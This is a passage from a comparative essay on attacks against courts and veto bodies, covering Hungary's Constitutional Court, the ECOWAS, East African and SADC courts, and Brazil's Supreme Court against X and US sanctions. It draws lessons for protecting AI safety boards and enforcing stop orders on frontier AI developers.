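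Clark's study cannot settle the argument about Roberts either, because it counts only federal laws and the Washington minimum wage was a state law. Roosevelt's bill was also far more serious than most of the other bills in the count, because a popular president backed it. Still, the study suggests that bills with no real chance of passing may be enough to make a veto body more cautious. If so, opponents could make such threats with very little effort.

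### Hungary's two-thirds majority

Hungary's Constitutional Court had an unusually strong record of striking down laws before the government acted against it. According to Versteeg, it struck down roughly a third of the legislation it reviewed in the years after 1990. In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53 percent of the vote, which gave it slightly more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament under the country's electoral system.

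Two-thirds of the members of Hungary's single-chamber parliament could change any part of the constitution in one vote. A clause from 1995 required four-fifths to agree on the procedure for writing a new constitution, but two-thirds could delete that clause, and Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to do so.

Fidesz changed how constitutional judges were appointed in July 2010, before it had lost an important case. Until then, a committee with one member from each party in parliament had nominated the judges, so the government needed support from some of the opposition. Fidesz gave the parties seats on the committee in proportion to their size, and could then nominate judges alone. Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, describe this as part of a systematic removal of the rules that had given the opposition a meaningful role. All three work for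 the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organization that often opposed Orbán's government.

The open conflict began when Parliament imposed a 98 percent tax on large severance payments to public employees, backdated to the start of 2010. Parliament had also amended the constitution to allow retroactive taxes on income gained "against good morals". In October the Court struck down the tax, reasoning that income people were legally entitled to was not gained against good morals.

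Fidesz announced its response the same day. In November parliament barred the Court from reviewing tax and budget laws except to protect a few rights, such as human dignity and freedom of religion. It also passed the tax again, this time backdating it to 2005. The judges got around part of this in May 2011 by ruling that taxing income from years already closed violated human dignity. But they did not recover their jurisdiction. In July they refused to review the content of the constitutional amendment that had removed it, although they warned that a majority could abuse the power to amend, as Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (2026) recounts.

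In 2011 parliament then packed the Court by enlarging it from 11 judges to 15. It also lengthened judges' terms from nine years to 12 and gave itself the power to choose the Court's president. With four new seats and one existing vacancy, Fidesz could fill five seats at once. It had filled two others in 2010, so by September 2011 it had chosen seven of the 15 judges, one short of a majority.

This helps explain why the Court could still resist in 2012. In July it struck down a rule that had forced ordinary judges to retire at 62 instead of 70. In December it annulled parts of a package of "transitional provisions" that parliament had passed separately and declared part of the constitution. The judges could not review the constitution itself, so they first asked whether the package really belonged to it, an approach Verfassungsblog calls "creative resistance".

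Parliament answered in March 2013 with the Fourth Amendment, which put many of the annulled provisions directly into the constitution. It also allowed the Court to review only the procedure by which parliament adopted a constitutional amendment, not the amendment's content. By the time the Court reviewed the Fourth Amendment that May, Fidesz had chosen most of its judges. The majority applied the new limit to the amendment that had introduced it. Judge András Bragyova objected that the Court should have used the constitution as it stood when parliament adopted the amendment, before the limit was added.

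Whenever the Court found a law unconstitutional, Fidesz had enough votes to lawfully change the constitution, so it never needed to defy the Court. The judges had a proper case before them in 2010 and published full reasons, so poor procedure on their part cannot explain the outcome. That counts against the idea that OpenAI's board could have protected itself just by running a better investigation.

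### What European courts could restore

The lower retirement age applied to ordinary judges and removed roughly a tenth of them within a year, including many who ran courts. Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down the rule only after most of the affected judges had left, and its ruling did not reinstate them.

In November 2012 the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that Hungary had broken EU law on age discrimination, because the new retirement rule was so abrupt that judges had no time to prepare for a large loss of income. Hungary's parliament then set a retirement age of 65, to be phased in over ten years, and let the dismissed judges choose between compensation and a return to work. Most did not return, and those who did could recover a leading position only if nobody else had filled it. The government therefore obeyed the ruling but kept much of what it had gained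 from the dismissals.

The ruling did not help the Constitutional Court, because EU law on age discrimination gave the European judges no way to reverse the court's enlargement, the new appointment rules or the loss of jurisdiction over taxes. In 2013, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the 98 percent tax had violated a former civil servant's property rights. It could order Hungary to compensate her, but it too could not restore the Constitutional Court's powers.

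### The same powers in new hands

On 12 April 2026 a new party, Tisza, led by Péter Magyar, defeated Fidesz with 54 percent of the vote. This gave Tisza 70 percent of the seats (Sadurski 2026, *Special Feature*). In 2022 Fidesz had won 67.8 percent of the seats with the same share of the vote. Magyar could now change the constitution as easily as Orbán had, and Tisza's Seventeenth Amendment passed on 13 July.

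The amendment reversed several of Fidesz's changes. It restored the Court's power to review tax and budget laws, let the judges elect their own president again, and returned their terms to nine years. It also restored the age limit of 70 that Fidesz had abolished. This ended the terms of four judges on 1 September, including the president, Péter Polt, a former chief prosecutor under Orbán. Another judge, Csaba Hende, had already lost his seat under a rule excluding people who had served the maximum time in parliament, according to Kovács (2026), in *Polt Péter és három másik alkotmánybíró megbízása is lejárt az Alaptörvény-módosítás miatt*.

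Opponents asked the Constitutional Court to stop the changes. In August it refused, saying it could review an amendment's procedure but not its content. That limit, which Fidesz had imposed in 2013, now prevented Fidesz-era judges from protecting their colleagues. Polt dissented and argued, much as the Court had in 2012, that the judges should first ask whether the new provisions belonged in a constitution. Some judges in the majority criticized the amendment but said they had no power to review it.

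Verfassungsblog calls the majority's position the safer and more convenient one. That may be true, but the judges were also following a 13-year-old precedent. They could have ruled this way because they feared Tisza or because they took their own case law seriously.

The removal of the four judges could be seen as retaliation or as repair. In its *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026), the Hungarian Helsinki Committee argued that protection from removal is meant to preserve the rule of law and can give way when officials have helped to dismantle it. Following the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, the Committee said that to remove such officials, the government must give clear public reasons, consult widely, avoid disproportionate harm, and choose successors through an independent procedure.

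Tisza met few of them. The government allowed five days for comments, although the law requires at least eight, and it explained some of the articles in one or two sentences. In *Hungary rushed constitutional changes undermine rule of law* (2026), Human Rights Watch criticized both the haste and the ending of sitting judges' terms. Fazekas and colleagues objected instead to the use of an age limit, because it removes judges for a reason unrelated to how they were chosen. They would have ended the terms of every judge whom Fidesz had chosen without the opposition.

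The new appointments are harder to defend than the removals. In July parliament elected Pál Sonnevend, Tisza's nominee, by 138 votes to six while Fidesz boycotted, according to ta3's *Maďarsko má nového ústavného sudcu. Nominanta Tiszy zvolili poslanci, Fidesz hlasovanie bojkotoval* (2026). On 15 September it elected five more Tisza nominees by 137 votes to six, according to ma.hu's *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új tagjait*. Tisza had chosen six of the 15 judges in about seven weeks. Sereg (2026) noted in *Alkotmánybíró-választások után* that the old system had stayed in place and that the opposition had no say. On 2 November the judges chose Sonnevend as their president, about 100 days after he joined the Court.

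Hungary's Constitutional Court has more formal power than it had under Orbán. It is unknown whether the Court will use that power against Tisza, and the first serious test would be a tax or budget law that the government badly wants.

### Why packing failed in Washington and worked in Budapest

Roosevelt needed only an ordinary law to pack the Supreme Court and failed, while Orbán had to change the constitution to pack Hungary's Constitutional Court and succeeded. This suggests that the size of the required majority is not what protects a court.

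The two cases differed in how many people had to agree and whether those people depended on the leader. Roosevelt's bill had to pass both houses of Congress and their committees, and a determined minority of senators could delay it with a filibuster. Democratic senators had their own voters and six-year terms, and most did not face an election the next year. Burton Wheeler, a Democrat who had supported much of the New Deal, led the opposition. In Hungary, only one chamber had to approve changes, and Fidesz members voted together.

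Hungary's president was not an effective second check. In July 2026, President Tamás Sulyok signed the amendment that ended his own term and complained that his office had become subservient to the executive, according to Telex's *Hungarian president signs amendment to Fundamental Law ending his mandate* (2026).

The two courts also behaved differently under threat. The US justices upheld the Labor Relations Act and Social Security while senators were still making up their minds, and Van Devanter's retirement gave Roosevelt a seat to fill. Wavering Democrats now had less reason to damage the Court because, in Whittington's terms, the harm from unwelcome decisions had fallen and an attack was worth less. The Hungarian judges kept ruling against the government through 2012 and lost more powers each time. Giving way probably would not have saved them, though, since Fidesz had taken control of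 appointments before the tax ruling.

Versteeg concludes that courts can do little to protect themselves once a determined majority attacks them, because a ruling against the attack works only if the attackers comply. The Hungarian case supports this. The American case suggests that resistance has to come from outside the court, in this instance from members of the president's own party who could oppose his plan without losing their seats.

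Fixing the number of members of an AI veto body in its founding document would prevent the simplest kind of packing, in which an ordinary majority adds seats. But a company charter that requires two-thirds of the votes for any change would not protect the body against a shareholder who holds 70 percent. It would be safer to also require consent from a second group that shareholders cannot appoint or dismiss, and to apply the same requirement to changes in the amendment rule itself, a protection that Hungary's four-fifths clause lacked.

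To address the source of the problem, Tisza announced plans in July 2026 for a more proportional electoral system that would make it harder for one party to win a constitutional majority, according to Teraz.sk's *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente* (2026). Fidesz governed with such a majority for a total of 14 years. Tisza would have to use its own two-thirds majority to pass the change, which would make it harder for Tisza to win one again.

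## Three African regional courts attacked by governments they had ruled against

Fidesz could change the rules of Hungary's Constitutional Court without anyone else's consent, but a government that wants to weaken an international court usually has to persuade other governments first. *Backlash against International Courts in West, East and Southern Africa* (Alter, Gathii and Helfer, 2016) compares three governments' attempts to do this.

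Each of the three courts belongs to a regional economic community, a group of neighbouring states that promote trade and follow some common rules. All three courts began work in the 2000s and let individuals sue governments directly. Changing a court's powers required a consensus of the member states, and no state could leave the court without leaving the community. Within a few years of opening, each court gave a ruling that angered a government, which then tried to punish the court. The Gambia failed, Kenya got part of what it wanted, and Zimbabwe put its court out of action. Because the courts were so similar, comparing them narrows down the possible reasons why the outcomes differed.

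Alter and her colleagues began their fieldwork in West Africa in 2011 and visited the other two regions in 2013 and 2014. They held two workshops and more than 50 interviews with officials, judges, lawyers and staff of the communities' secretariats. They needed the interviews because leaders had made many of the decisions behind closed doors. But many of the people they cite are judges and human rights lawyers, who mostly sided with the courts.

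### West Africa: The Gambia's proposals fail

In 2007 a press freedom group brought two cases on behalf of Gambian journalists to the court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), which then had 15 members. The group alleged that President Yahya Jammeh's government had detained and tortured both men for publishing critical articles. The government ignored the first case, Ebrima Manneh's, and in June 2008 the court ordered it to release him and pay him $100,000. Musa Saidykhan's case was harder to ignore because he had escaped abroad with clear signs of torture. The Gambia called his case an affront to its sovereignty, but the judges rejected its objections in June 2009.

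That September The Gambia asked the ECOWAS Commission, the community's secretariat, to change the court's rules. The Gambia's proposals would have required victims to try their own country's courts first and then sue within 12 months. In human rights cases, the regional court could apply only treaties that the accused state had ratified. The Gambia also wanted an appeals procedure, a ban on anonymous cases, and a ban on cases already before other international bodies.

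Much of this looked routine, and most international human rights courts do expect victims to go to national courts first. But Jammeh tightly controlled Gambian judges, so few victims could have hoped for a fair hearing at home. The Gambia had also not ratified the UN Convention against Torture, and that might have ended Saidykhan's case.

The Commission's legal staff told the judges about the proposals and alerted lawyers and human rights groups before regional experts met to review the proposals. Eleven groups published a statement explaining what the changes would do, and two groups asked the court for an emergency order to block the changes. Two days after that request, legal experts from across the region met in Abuja, Nigeria's capital, and recommended against narrowing the court's powers. The justice ministers agreed a week later. Accounts differ on whether they were unanimous, voted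 nine to six, or let The Gambia withdraw the proposals. If the vote was nine to six, the proposals came closer to passing than the outcome suggests.

The court kept all its powers, but The Gambia did not obey it. In 2011 the government denied responsibility for Manneh's death. When Alter and colleagues published their study, it had complied with neither the Manneh ruling nor a 2010 judgment awarding Saidykhan $200,000. The judges continued to condemn clear abuses but were cautious about stretching their authority.

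### East Africa: new rules in 17 days

In 2006, Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania were the only members of the East African Community. Its treaty requires each national parliament to elect members of a regional legislature, but Kenya's government had instead divided the country's seats among the parties. Opposition politicians sued at the East African Court of Justice. On 27 November the judges called this a "fictitious election" and temporarily barred community officials from recognizing Kenya's nominees. The order delayed the legislature's next session by more than six months.

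Kenya's attorney general, Amos Wako, first tried to persuade Uganda and Tanzania to abolish the court, but they refused. Kenya then tried to remove the two Kenyan judges from the case. Its solicitor general visited one of them, the court's president, and threatened to publicly accuse both of corruption unless they withdrew. They refused, and their colleagues backed them. The public hearing went badly for Kenya, which had earlier commended one of the judges for his service and wished him a "prosperous time" at the regional court. The government withdrew its complaint against him and apologized.

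Kenya had more success with changes to the treaty. The day after the ruling, the community's ministers called for a study of the court's jurisdiction, and two days later the three presidents endorsed a restructuring. Wako drafted the amendments himself and chaired the meeting of attorneys general that finalized them on 7 December. The ministers approved them the next day, and the three governments adopted them one after another. On 14 December, 17 days after the ruling, the presidents endorsed them on the sidelines of an unrelated meeting.

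The amendments created an appeals division and gave individuals only two months to challenge a government's action. They excluded from the court's jurisdiction questions that the treaty leaves to national institutions. They also made alleged misconduct in a judge's home country a ground for suspension or removal. Many of the judges still sat on national courts, so a government could now put a judge's regional post at risk by opening an investigation at home. A Kenyan court later found that the corruption investigation of one of the two judges was unfair.

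The community's rules required consultation with civil society, but the secretariat apparently consulted nobody. The East African Law Society, a regional lawyers' association, challenged the amendments before the same court that the amendments had altered. In August 2008 the judges agreed that the governments had broken the treaty, but they let the amendments stand because they thought the violation was not deliberate and was unlikely to recur. This looks like a strategic retreat. The consultation rule also had a gap, since it did not make changes void if they were made without consultation.

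Kenya nevertheless lost the original dispute. The court confirmed its order in March 2007, and Uganda and Tanzania refused to help Kenya evade it. In May Kenya's parliament changed its rules and held a new election.

Kenya probably obeyed partly because Community officials could enforce the order without its consent, by keeping its nominees out of the legislature. In West Africa, by contrast, only the Gambian government could have released Manneh.

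The amendments had mixed effects. The appeals judges applied the two-month deadline strictly, which defeated several credible complaints of human rights violations. But both divisions kept hearing such complaints, even though the treaty requires the states to first adopt a separate protocol giving the court this jurisdiction.

### Southern Africa: Zimbabwe empties the SADC Tribunal

After Zimbabwe's independence, a small number of white farmers still owned the best land. President Robert Mugabe's government first bought farms from willing sellers, then began seizing others. It also amended the constitution to bar Zimbabwe's courts from hearing disputes over seizures without compensation. South Africa's highest court later explained in *Law Society of South Africa and Others v President of the Republic* (2018) that this left only the Tribunal of the Southern African Development Community (SADC)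 to hear those disputes.

Mike Campbell, a white farmer, sued Zimbabwe at the Tribunal in October 2007, and 77 others joined the case. After an early order in Campbell's favour, Mugabe's supporters kidnapped and beat Campbell and his son-in-law and burned their farm. In November 2008 the Tribunal ruled that Zimbabwe had denied the farmers access to justice, discriminated by race and failed to pay fair compensation. The judges accepted that redistributing land to poor and landless people might be lawful, but found that most of it had gone to members of the ruling party.

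Alter and colleagues suggest that a ruling only on access to justice would have given the farmers a mostly symbolic victory. But the findings on discrimination and compensation threatened Mugabe's whole land programme. Mugabe called the decision "nonsense, absolute nonsense". In June 2009 the Tribunal found Zimbabwe in contempt and reported this to the Summit, the meeting of SADC's heads of state, which can impose sanctions.

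Zimbabwe's justice minister, Patrick Chinamasa, responded with a 42-page memorandum arguing that the Tribunal had never legally existed, because two-thirds of the member states had not ratified its founding protocol. SADC's justice ministers and an outside review both rejected this argument, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *Regional legal consultative meeting on the SADC Tribunal review process* (2011).

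By then Zimbabwe had found it easier to block the appointment of judges, which required every member state's agreement. Mugabe had withdrawn the Zimbabwean judge in 2009, and the terms of five other judges were about to end. In August 2010 the Summit ordered the outside review but appointed nobody, which left the Tribunal with four judges, too few to accept new cases. SADC's executive secretary insisted that nobody had decided to suspend the Tribunal, while Zimbabwe told the press that the Summit had done so. In May 2011 the leaders declared a moratorium on new cases and hearings, and again made no appointments. By mid-2013 the last contracts had run out.

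The justice ministers tried to save part of the Tribunal with a 2012 draft that kept individuals' right to sue but made jurisdiction over human rights depend on a further agreement. The Summit called instead for a tribunal that would hear only disputes between states. The Zimbabwean's *SADC leaders clamp down on human rights court* (2012) quotes Nicole Fritz, whose organization had campaigned for the Tribunal, as saying that states almost never bring such cases.

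Several people told Alter and colleagues that in 2012 the leaders had in fact sent the question back to the ministers, and that Zimbabwe and SADC officials had doctored the communiqué. This is hard to check because SADC has not circulated the signed decisions. Nine leaders did sign a protocol with the same restriction in August 2014.

The farmers did recover a little money through South Africa's courts. Zimbabwe paid $20,000 to stop them from seizing its property there. This was also third-party enforcement, but it worked only against property Zimbabwe owned in a country with independent courts.

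### The South African judgment and the Tribunal today

South African lawyers and dispossessed farmers also sued their president, Jacob Zuma, for his part in the Summit's decisions. In December 2018 the Constitutional Court of South Africa ruled that his support for the suspension and his signature on the 2014 protocol were unconstitutional, unlawful and irrational. It ordered the president to withdraw the signature. Lawyers for Human Rights (2018) reported that the judges ruled this way partly because Zuma's actions had violated the SADC treaty's amendment procedure. Chief Justice Mogoeng Mogoeng wrote that Zimbabwe had found "a willing ally in South Africa", according to a Southern Africa Litigation Centre news release.

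The government's lawyers had argued that the case was premature because parliament had not yet considered the protocol. Mogoeng answered that other states could ratify it in the meantime and that citizens might then lose their rights permanently. The judgment was strong, but it came eight years after the Tribunal lost its quorum. It bound only South Africa, and a national court cannot appoint judges to a regional one.

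When the court ruled, no state had ratified the 2014 protocol. It cannot take effect until two-thirds of them do, according to the trade law centre tralac. Zimbabwe therefore did not need the new protocol to stop individuals from suing, because the empty seats already prevented it.

Efforts to revive the Tribunal have moved slowly. In July 2025 SADC's justice ministers asked for a face-to-face meeting of legal experts, but that August's Summit did not discuss the matter, according to *SADC makes tentative move to revive suspended Tribunal* (Fabricius, 2025). It is unclear whether a revived Tribunal would hear individuals' complaints. One legal expert told Fabricius that a weaker version was more likely, and found it suspicious that a newspaper close to Zimbabwe's ruling party seemed to welcome the revival.

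The justice ministers met again in June 2026 in Victoria Falls. A regional farmers' group wrote to them that the old Tribunal still legally exists and needs only judges, and it threatened to sue if they gave no date for appointments (CITE's *Regional farmers’ group calls for revival of SADC Tribunal* (2026)). SADC's communiqué after its August Summit does not mention the Tribunal (SADC, 2026). SADC's governments can evidently agree on judges when they want a court to work. On 30 November, six new judges took office at a different court, the SADC Administrative Tribunal, which handles SADC's internal disputes (allAfrica's *SADC Administrative Tribunal Honours Outgoing Justices and Swears in New Members* (2026)).

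### Consultation, delay and organized supporters

| | ECOWAS Court | East African Court of Justice | SADC Tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offended government | The Gambia | Kenya | Zimbabwe |
| Time from ruling to joint decision on the attack | 16 months | 17 days | 45 months |
| Harm to the court | None | Shorter deadlines, an appeals division, easier removal of judges | No judges, so no cases |
| Did the government obey? | No | Yes | No, apart from a small payment in South Africa |

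Alter and colleagues start their explanation with the consensus rule, which in principle lets one friendly government block a change. A government attacking the court therefore has to rush the others, mislead them or wear them down. Whether this works depends a good deal on the secretariat, which organizes meetings, sets agendas and circulates documents. If its staff follow the consultation rules, the court's supporters learn of a proposal in time to publicize the motive behind it and argue against it. Governments that might have gone along quietly then have to do so under public scrutiny.

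Someone must also be ready to use that time. In West Africa, human rights groups and the regional bar association had worked with the ECOWAS Commission for years. The East African Law Society had a steady income from lawyers' compulsory fees and an office in the same city as the court, but Kenya acted too fast for it. The lawyers' association in Southern Africa relied on volunteers because national bar associations often paid their dues late or not at all. It was based in South Africa, while the secretariat was in Botswana and the Tribunal in Namibia. Foreign-funded organizations, which Mugabe could dismiss as fronts for the West, did much of the campaigning.

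This account fits The Gambia and Kenya well. The Gambia's attack failed after legal staff in West Africa gave warning, while Kenya got its amendments after the East African secretariat let it skip the consultation.

Zimbabwe's case fits the pattern less well, because the attack that took longest did the most damage. The Tribunal's supporters had years to organize. They won over the justice ministers more than once, and when the secretariat would not release the outside review, somebody posted it online. But delay protects a veto body only if the body can keep working in the meantime. The judges' terms were running out, so each delay helped Mugabe.

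The study is also not very convincing about why the judges took such risks. It suggests they expected lawyers and officials to support them, but the judges told the researchers they were following the law. The SADC judges had the weakest support but were the most confrontational, the opposite of what this theory predicts.

### Other explanations

Each government's influence may have mattered more than procedure. The Gambia was small and had few allies, while Kenya was the leading power in its region. Zimbabwe's economy had collapsed, but other leaders admired Mugabe for helping to end white minority rule. Alter and colleagues accept that other governments risked little by opposing Jammeh. But they point out that several of his neighbours had their own reasons to weaken the court, that many of its pending cases were against Nigeria, the region's strongest state, and that The Gambia's proposals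 were the mildest of the three. These points are fair, but they show only that The Gambia could have won. A more influential government might well have won with the same proposals.

The subject of the ruling is a more serious rival explanation, because a court lost more when other governments had more sympathy for the state it had ruled against. No government would openly defend torturing journalists. Kenya's case concerned the boundary between regional and national law, on which people could reasonably disagree. Land taken under colonial rule was a grievance across Southern Africa, and a former official of the lawyers' association said leaders there sympathized with Zimbabwe's warning that "if it happens to us, it happens to you next".

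Alter and colleagues reply that the justice ministers repeatedly backed compromises that kept individuals' right to sue, so the land issue did not make the Tribunal's fate inevitable. But the heads of state made the decision, and they would have had to obey later rulings. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of a ruling's subject from the effect of the procedure. A better test would be an unpopular ruling against an influential government in a community whose secretariat insisted on full consultation.

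The appointment rules probably deserve more weight than the study gives them. It argues that such rules can make judges bold or timid but can't explain whether an attack succeeds, yet its own account of Zimbabwe suggests otherwise. The SADC protocol had no rule for when a judge's term ended and the states appointed nobody. The ECOWAS protocol keeps judges in office until their successors start work, and when member states delayed appointments for several years, the existing judges kept hearing cases. With the same clause, the SADC Tribunal would not have lost its quorum in 2010 just because terms had expired. Zimbabwe would then have needed the other governments to vote openly to close the court. They might have done so, given the anger over land, but it would have been harder than appointing nobody.

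A safety board at an AI company could lose its quorum in the same way if its members served fixed terms and a major shareholder had to approve every appointment. Keeping members in office until their successors arrive would prevent this. But once their terms had expired, the shareholder could remove them at any time by agreeing to a successor, so they might hesitate to block an important release.

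## Brazil's Supreme Court against X and the United States government, 2024 to 2026

The farmers who won against Zimbabwe recovered only $20,000, because they could seize hardly any of Zimbabwe's property abroad. Elon Musk's social network X refused to obey Brazil's Supreme Court in August 2024 but gave in after 39 days. The court was in a much stronger position than the farmers, because X had money in Brazilian banks and its Brazilian users connected through internet providers that the court could command.

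In 2025 the US government tried to punish the judge behind the orders, Alexandre de Moraes, over a different case, the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. The court convicted Bolsonaro anyway. Moraes was still a justice in November 2026, but by then the chief justice had taken away part of his power.

### X closes its Brazilian office

Moraes led several connected investigations into online attacks on the court and into an attempt to keep Bolsonaro in power after he lost the 2022 election. In April 2024 Musk vowed to defy an order to block certain accounts on X, and Moraes began investigating him for obstruction of justice, according to Axios' *Brazilian Supreme Court panel upholds X ban* (2024).

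On 7 August Moraes gave X two hours to block several profiles whose owners he suspected of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. Google and Meta also received orders to block the profiles and complied, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *Primeira Turma do STF tem unanimidade para suspensão do X no Brasil* (2024). X did not, and Moraes fined it 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. He also threatened to arrest its legal representative in Brazil, according to DW. On 17 August X announced that it was closing its Brazilian office and withdrew the representative.

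X may have hoped that this would put it beyond the court's reach, but it kept serving Brazilian users. In 2022 the court had ordered the messaging app Telegram suspended for having no representative in the country. Telegram named one and was allowed to continue, according to Congresso em Foco's *1ª Turma do STF decide nesta segunda se mantém ou derruba suspensão*. On 28 August Moraes gave Musk 24 hours to name a representative for X, and Musk let the deadline pass.

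### Network operators and banks carry out the order

On 30 August Moraes ordered X suspended throughout Brazil until it obeyed all the court's orders, named a representative and paid its fines, which then totalled about 18.5 million reais ($3.3 million). In the vote he submitted to his colleagues, Moraes (2024) relied on Brazil's 2014 internet law. He gave the telecoms regulator, Anatel, 24 hours to carry out the order, which it did by telling internet providers to block X.

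The order also required Google and Apple to make the X app unusable, according to En Segundos' *Juez ordena suspender la red social X en Brasil* (2024), but Moraes suspended that requirement the same day. He set a fine of 50,000 reais a day for anyone who got around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes users appear to be in another country.

Starlink, the satellite internet service that Musk also controls, was the provider most likely to refuse. Moraes had already frozen its Brazilian accounts to make it cover X's fines, and Starlink told Anatel that it would not block X until he released them. Another justice, Cristiano Zanin, kept the accounts frozen, and Starlink appealed (Correio Braziliense's *STF mantém bloqueio do X; Starlink recorre*, 2024). On 3 September, Starlink agreed to block X, though it still called the freeze illegal (ABC News' *Musk's Starlink backtracks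 and will comply with judge's order to block X*). Starlink needed a licence from Anatel to serve its Brazilian customers, so refusing could have destroyed its business there.

A panel of five of the court's 11 justices, including Moraes, had unanimously upheld the block the day before. The vote weakened Musk's portrayal of Moraes as a renegade, as the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil Supreme Court panel unanimously upholds judge's decision to block X nationwide* (2024) pointed out.

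The block failed for about two days in mid-September, after X moved its traffic to servers run by the internet company Cloudflare. Providers could not block those servers without cutting off many other sites. X called the change inadvertent, and Anatel restored the block once Cloudflare separated X's traffic.

The court collected most of the fines without X's cooperation. On 11 September Moraes ordered the transfer of 18.35 million reais from the frozen accounts of X and Starlink to the treasury, then released the accounts, according to JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024). X also owed 10 million reais for the two days of renewed access and 300,000 for having no representative, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *Moraes autoriza X a voltar a operar no Brasil* (2024). The fines totaled about 28.6 million reais, or roughly $5 million. X paid the rest, blocked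 the profiles and appointed a representative, and Moraes let it return on 8 October.

### Tariffs, visa bans and sanctions

Bolsonaro's trial brought the court into conflict with a more powerful opponent, the US government. Prosecutors accused him of leading a plot to stay in office, and Moraes oversaw the case. US President Donald Trump, a longtime ally of Bolsonaro, called the case a "witch hunt". In July 2025 Trump announced a 50 percent tariff on Brazilian goods, citing the trial as one reason, and the State Department revoked the US visas of Moraes and several other justices.

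On 30 July the US Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Moraes under the Global Magnitsky Act, a law aimed at corrupt officials and people who commit serious human rights abuses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused him of "an oppressive campaign of censorship", arbitrary detentions and politicized prosecutions (AP's *US sanctions Brazil's Supreme Court justice overseeing case against Bolsonaro* (2025)). Trump also declared a national emergency over Brazil.

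The sanctions relied on third parties, much as Moraes's own orders had. They froze any property he had in the United States and barred Americans from dealing with him. The law firm Clifford Chance warned in *OFAC Designates Brazilian Supreme Court Justice Alexandre de Moraes* (2025) that Brazilian banks serving him would immediately have to keep those dealings free of anything American, which could include a dollar payment or a US card network. In August, Justice Flávio Dino ruled that foreign orders have no automatic force in Brazil, so banks risked punishment in one country for obeying the other.

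On 11 September a panel of the court convicted Bolsonaro by four votes to one and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. The US responded by sanctioning Moraes's wife, Viviane Barci de Moraes, and the Lex Institute, which she leads. Bolsonaro began serving his sentence in November.

The US lifted all these sanctions on 12 December, less than five months after the first, although the court had not changed its ruling. The Treasury gave no immediate explanation (The Independent's *US removes Brazilian Supreme Court justice and his wife from sanctions list* (2025)). By then Trump had begun rolling back the tariffs, including those on coffee and beef, which had raised costs for American buyers. He had also discussed the sanctions with Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, ten days earlier (Bloomberg's *Trump Says Brazil's Lula Discussed Sanctions, Trade in Call* (2025)).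 According to Reuters' *US lifts sanctions on Brazil judge targeted by Trump* (2025), the reversal showed how quickly Trump had moved on from defending Bolsonaro. Brazil's lower house had voted that week to shorten the sentences of people convicted over the coup attempt, which may have made it easier for Trump to back down.

### Why neither opponent got its way

Only X could block the profiles and appoint a representative, but the court could use banks and internet providers to make refusal expensive. The fines alone were probably too small to matter to Musk, since X had let them pile up for weeks. Losing one of its biggest markets was a more serious threat to X, and the court could carry it out without X's consent.

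X also tried to pull out of Brazil. A threatened walkout had defeated OpenAI's directors because employees could take their skills to Microsoft, but X could not take its Brazilian users with it.

The US government could sanction the judges, but it had no say in who sat on the court. Brazilian justices can serve until they are 75, and only Brazil's Senate can impeach them. Sanctions could therefore work only by frightening judges into changing their votes. The conviction suggests that the sanctions failed, although nobody knows how the judges would have voted without them.

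The Brazilian government also supported the court in both disputes. Lula said the world was "not obliged to put up with Musk's far-right ideology", and Anatel carried out the block promptly. Hungary's judges and the SADC Tribunal had no such support, because they depended on the governments they ruled against. Brazil's experience is therefore good evidence that a veto can survive pressure from a foreign company or government, but it shows much less about what happens when a veto targets the veto body's own government.

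A government could enforce a stop order on a frontier model in a similar way, through cloud providers, app stores and banks. The order would be weaker abroad. X kept running in the rest of the world during the block, and Brazil could not have used these methods to stop a company from training a model in another country. Enforcement is also harder if the developer owns the infrastructure, as Musk did with Starlink, because the government then has to rely on the target to enforce the order against itself. Brazil overcame this because Starlink had its own money and customers in Brazil.

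### The case against Moraes

Moraes's critics object above all that he both investigated people and judged them. In March 2019 Dias Toffoli, then chief justice, opened an inquiry into attacks on the court, which became known as the fake news inquiry. He did so on his own initiative and assigned it to Moraes without the usual random draw, according to Giovanni (2026), in *Fim do inquérito das Fake News não encerra 104 procedimentos relacionados*. One justice was therefore running an investigation in which the justices were the alleged victims. The prosecutor general tried to close the inquiry a month after it opened, but Moraes refused.

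Moraes had a similar range of powers over X. He decided which profiles it had to block, set the fines, judged whether it had complied and froze another company's money to secure payment. He then voted on whether his own order was lawful.

He also sealed orders to block profiles, so outsiders could not check whether the account holders had broken the law. Musk published one of these orders when he closed X's office (O Jacaré's *OAB pedirá ao STF revisão de multa para usuário que acessar X* (2024)).

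The block affected far more people than the investigation did. Roughly 40 million Brazilians used X at least monthly, according to DW's *Brazil* (2024), and they lost access in the weeks before local elections. Even the narrower orders restricted lawful speech, because someone with a blocked profile cannot use it to post anything. The VPN fine could apply to people who had no part in the case and no chance to contest it. Brazil's bar association said it would ask the court to review the fine. Justice Luiz Fux voted for the block but wrote that it should not reach people and companies who "had not taken part in the proceedings", as Brasil de Fato reported.

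Moraes's defenders reply that X could have appealed, as Starlink did, but chose defiance. An advisory council to Brazil's Congress, the Conselho de Comunicação Social, called the closure of X's office an abusive attempt to escape the law. Moraes also told X from the start what it had to do to end the block, and lifted it once X had complied. The full court upheld the fake news inquiry in 2020 by ten votes to one. The danger to the court was also real, as Bolsonaro's supporters showed when they stormed its building on 8 January 2023.

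These are good answers to X's complaints about its own treatment. Moraes was also not acting alone, since the other four judges on the panel voted with him. But X's defiance does not justify fining its users, and approval by other judges does not make secret orders easier for the public to check. The concentration of power in Moraes's hands is even harder to defend, especially after what happened in 2026.

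### The chief justice takes over the inquiry

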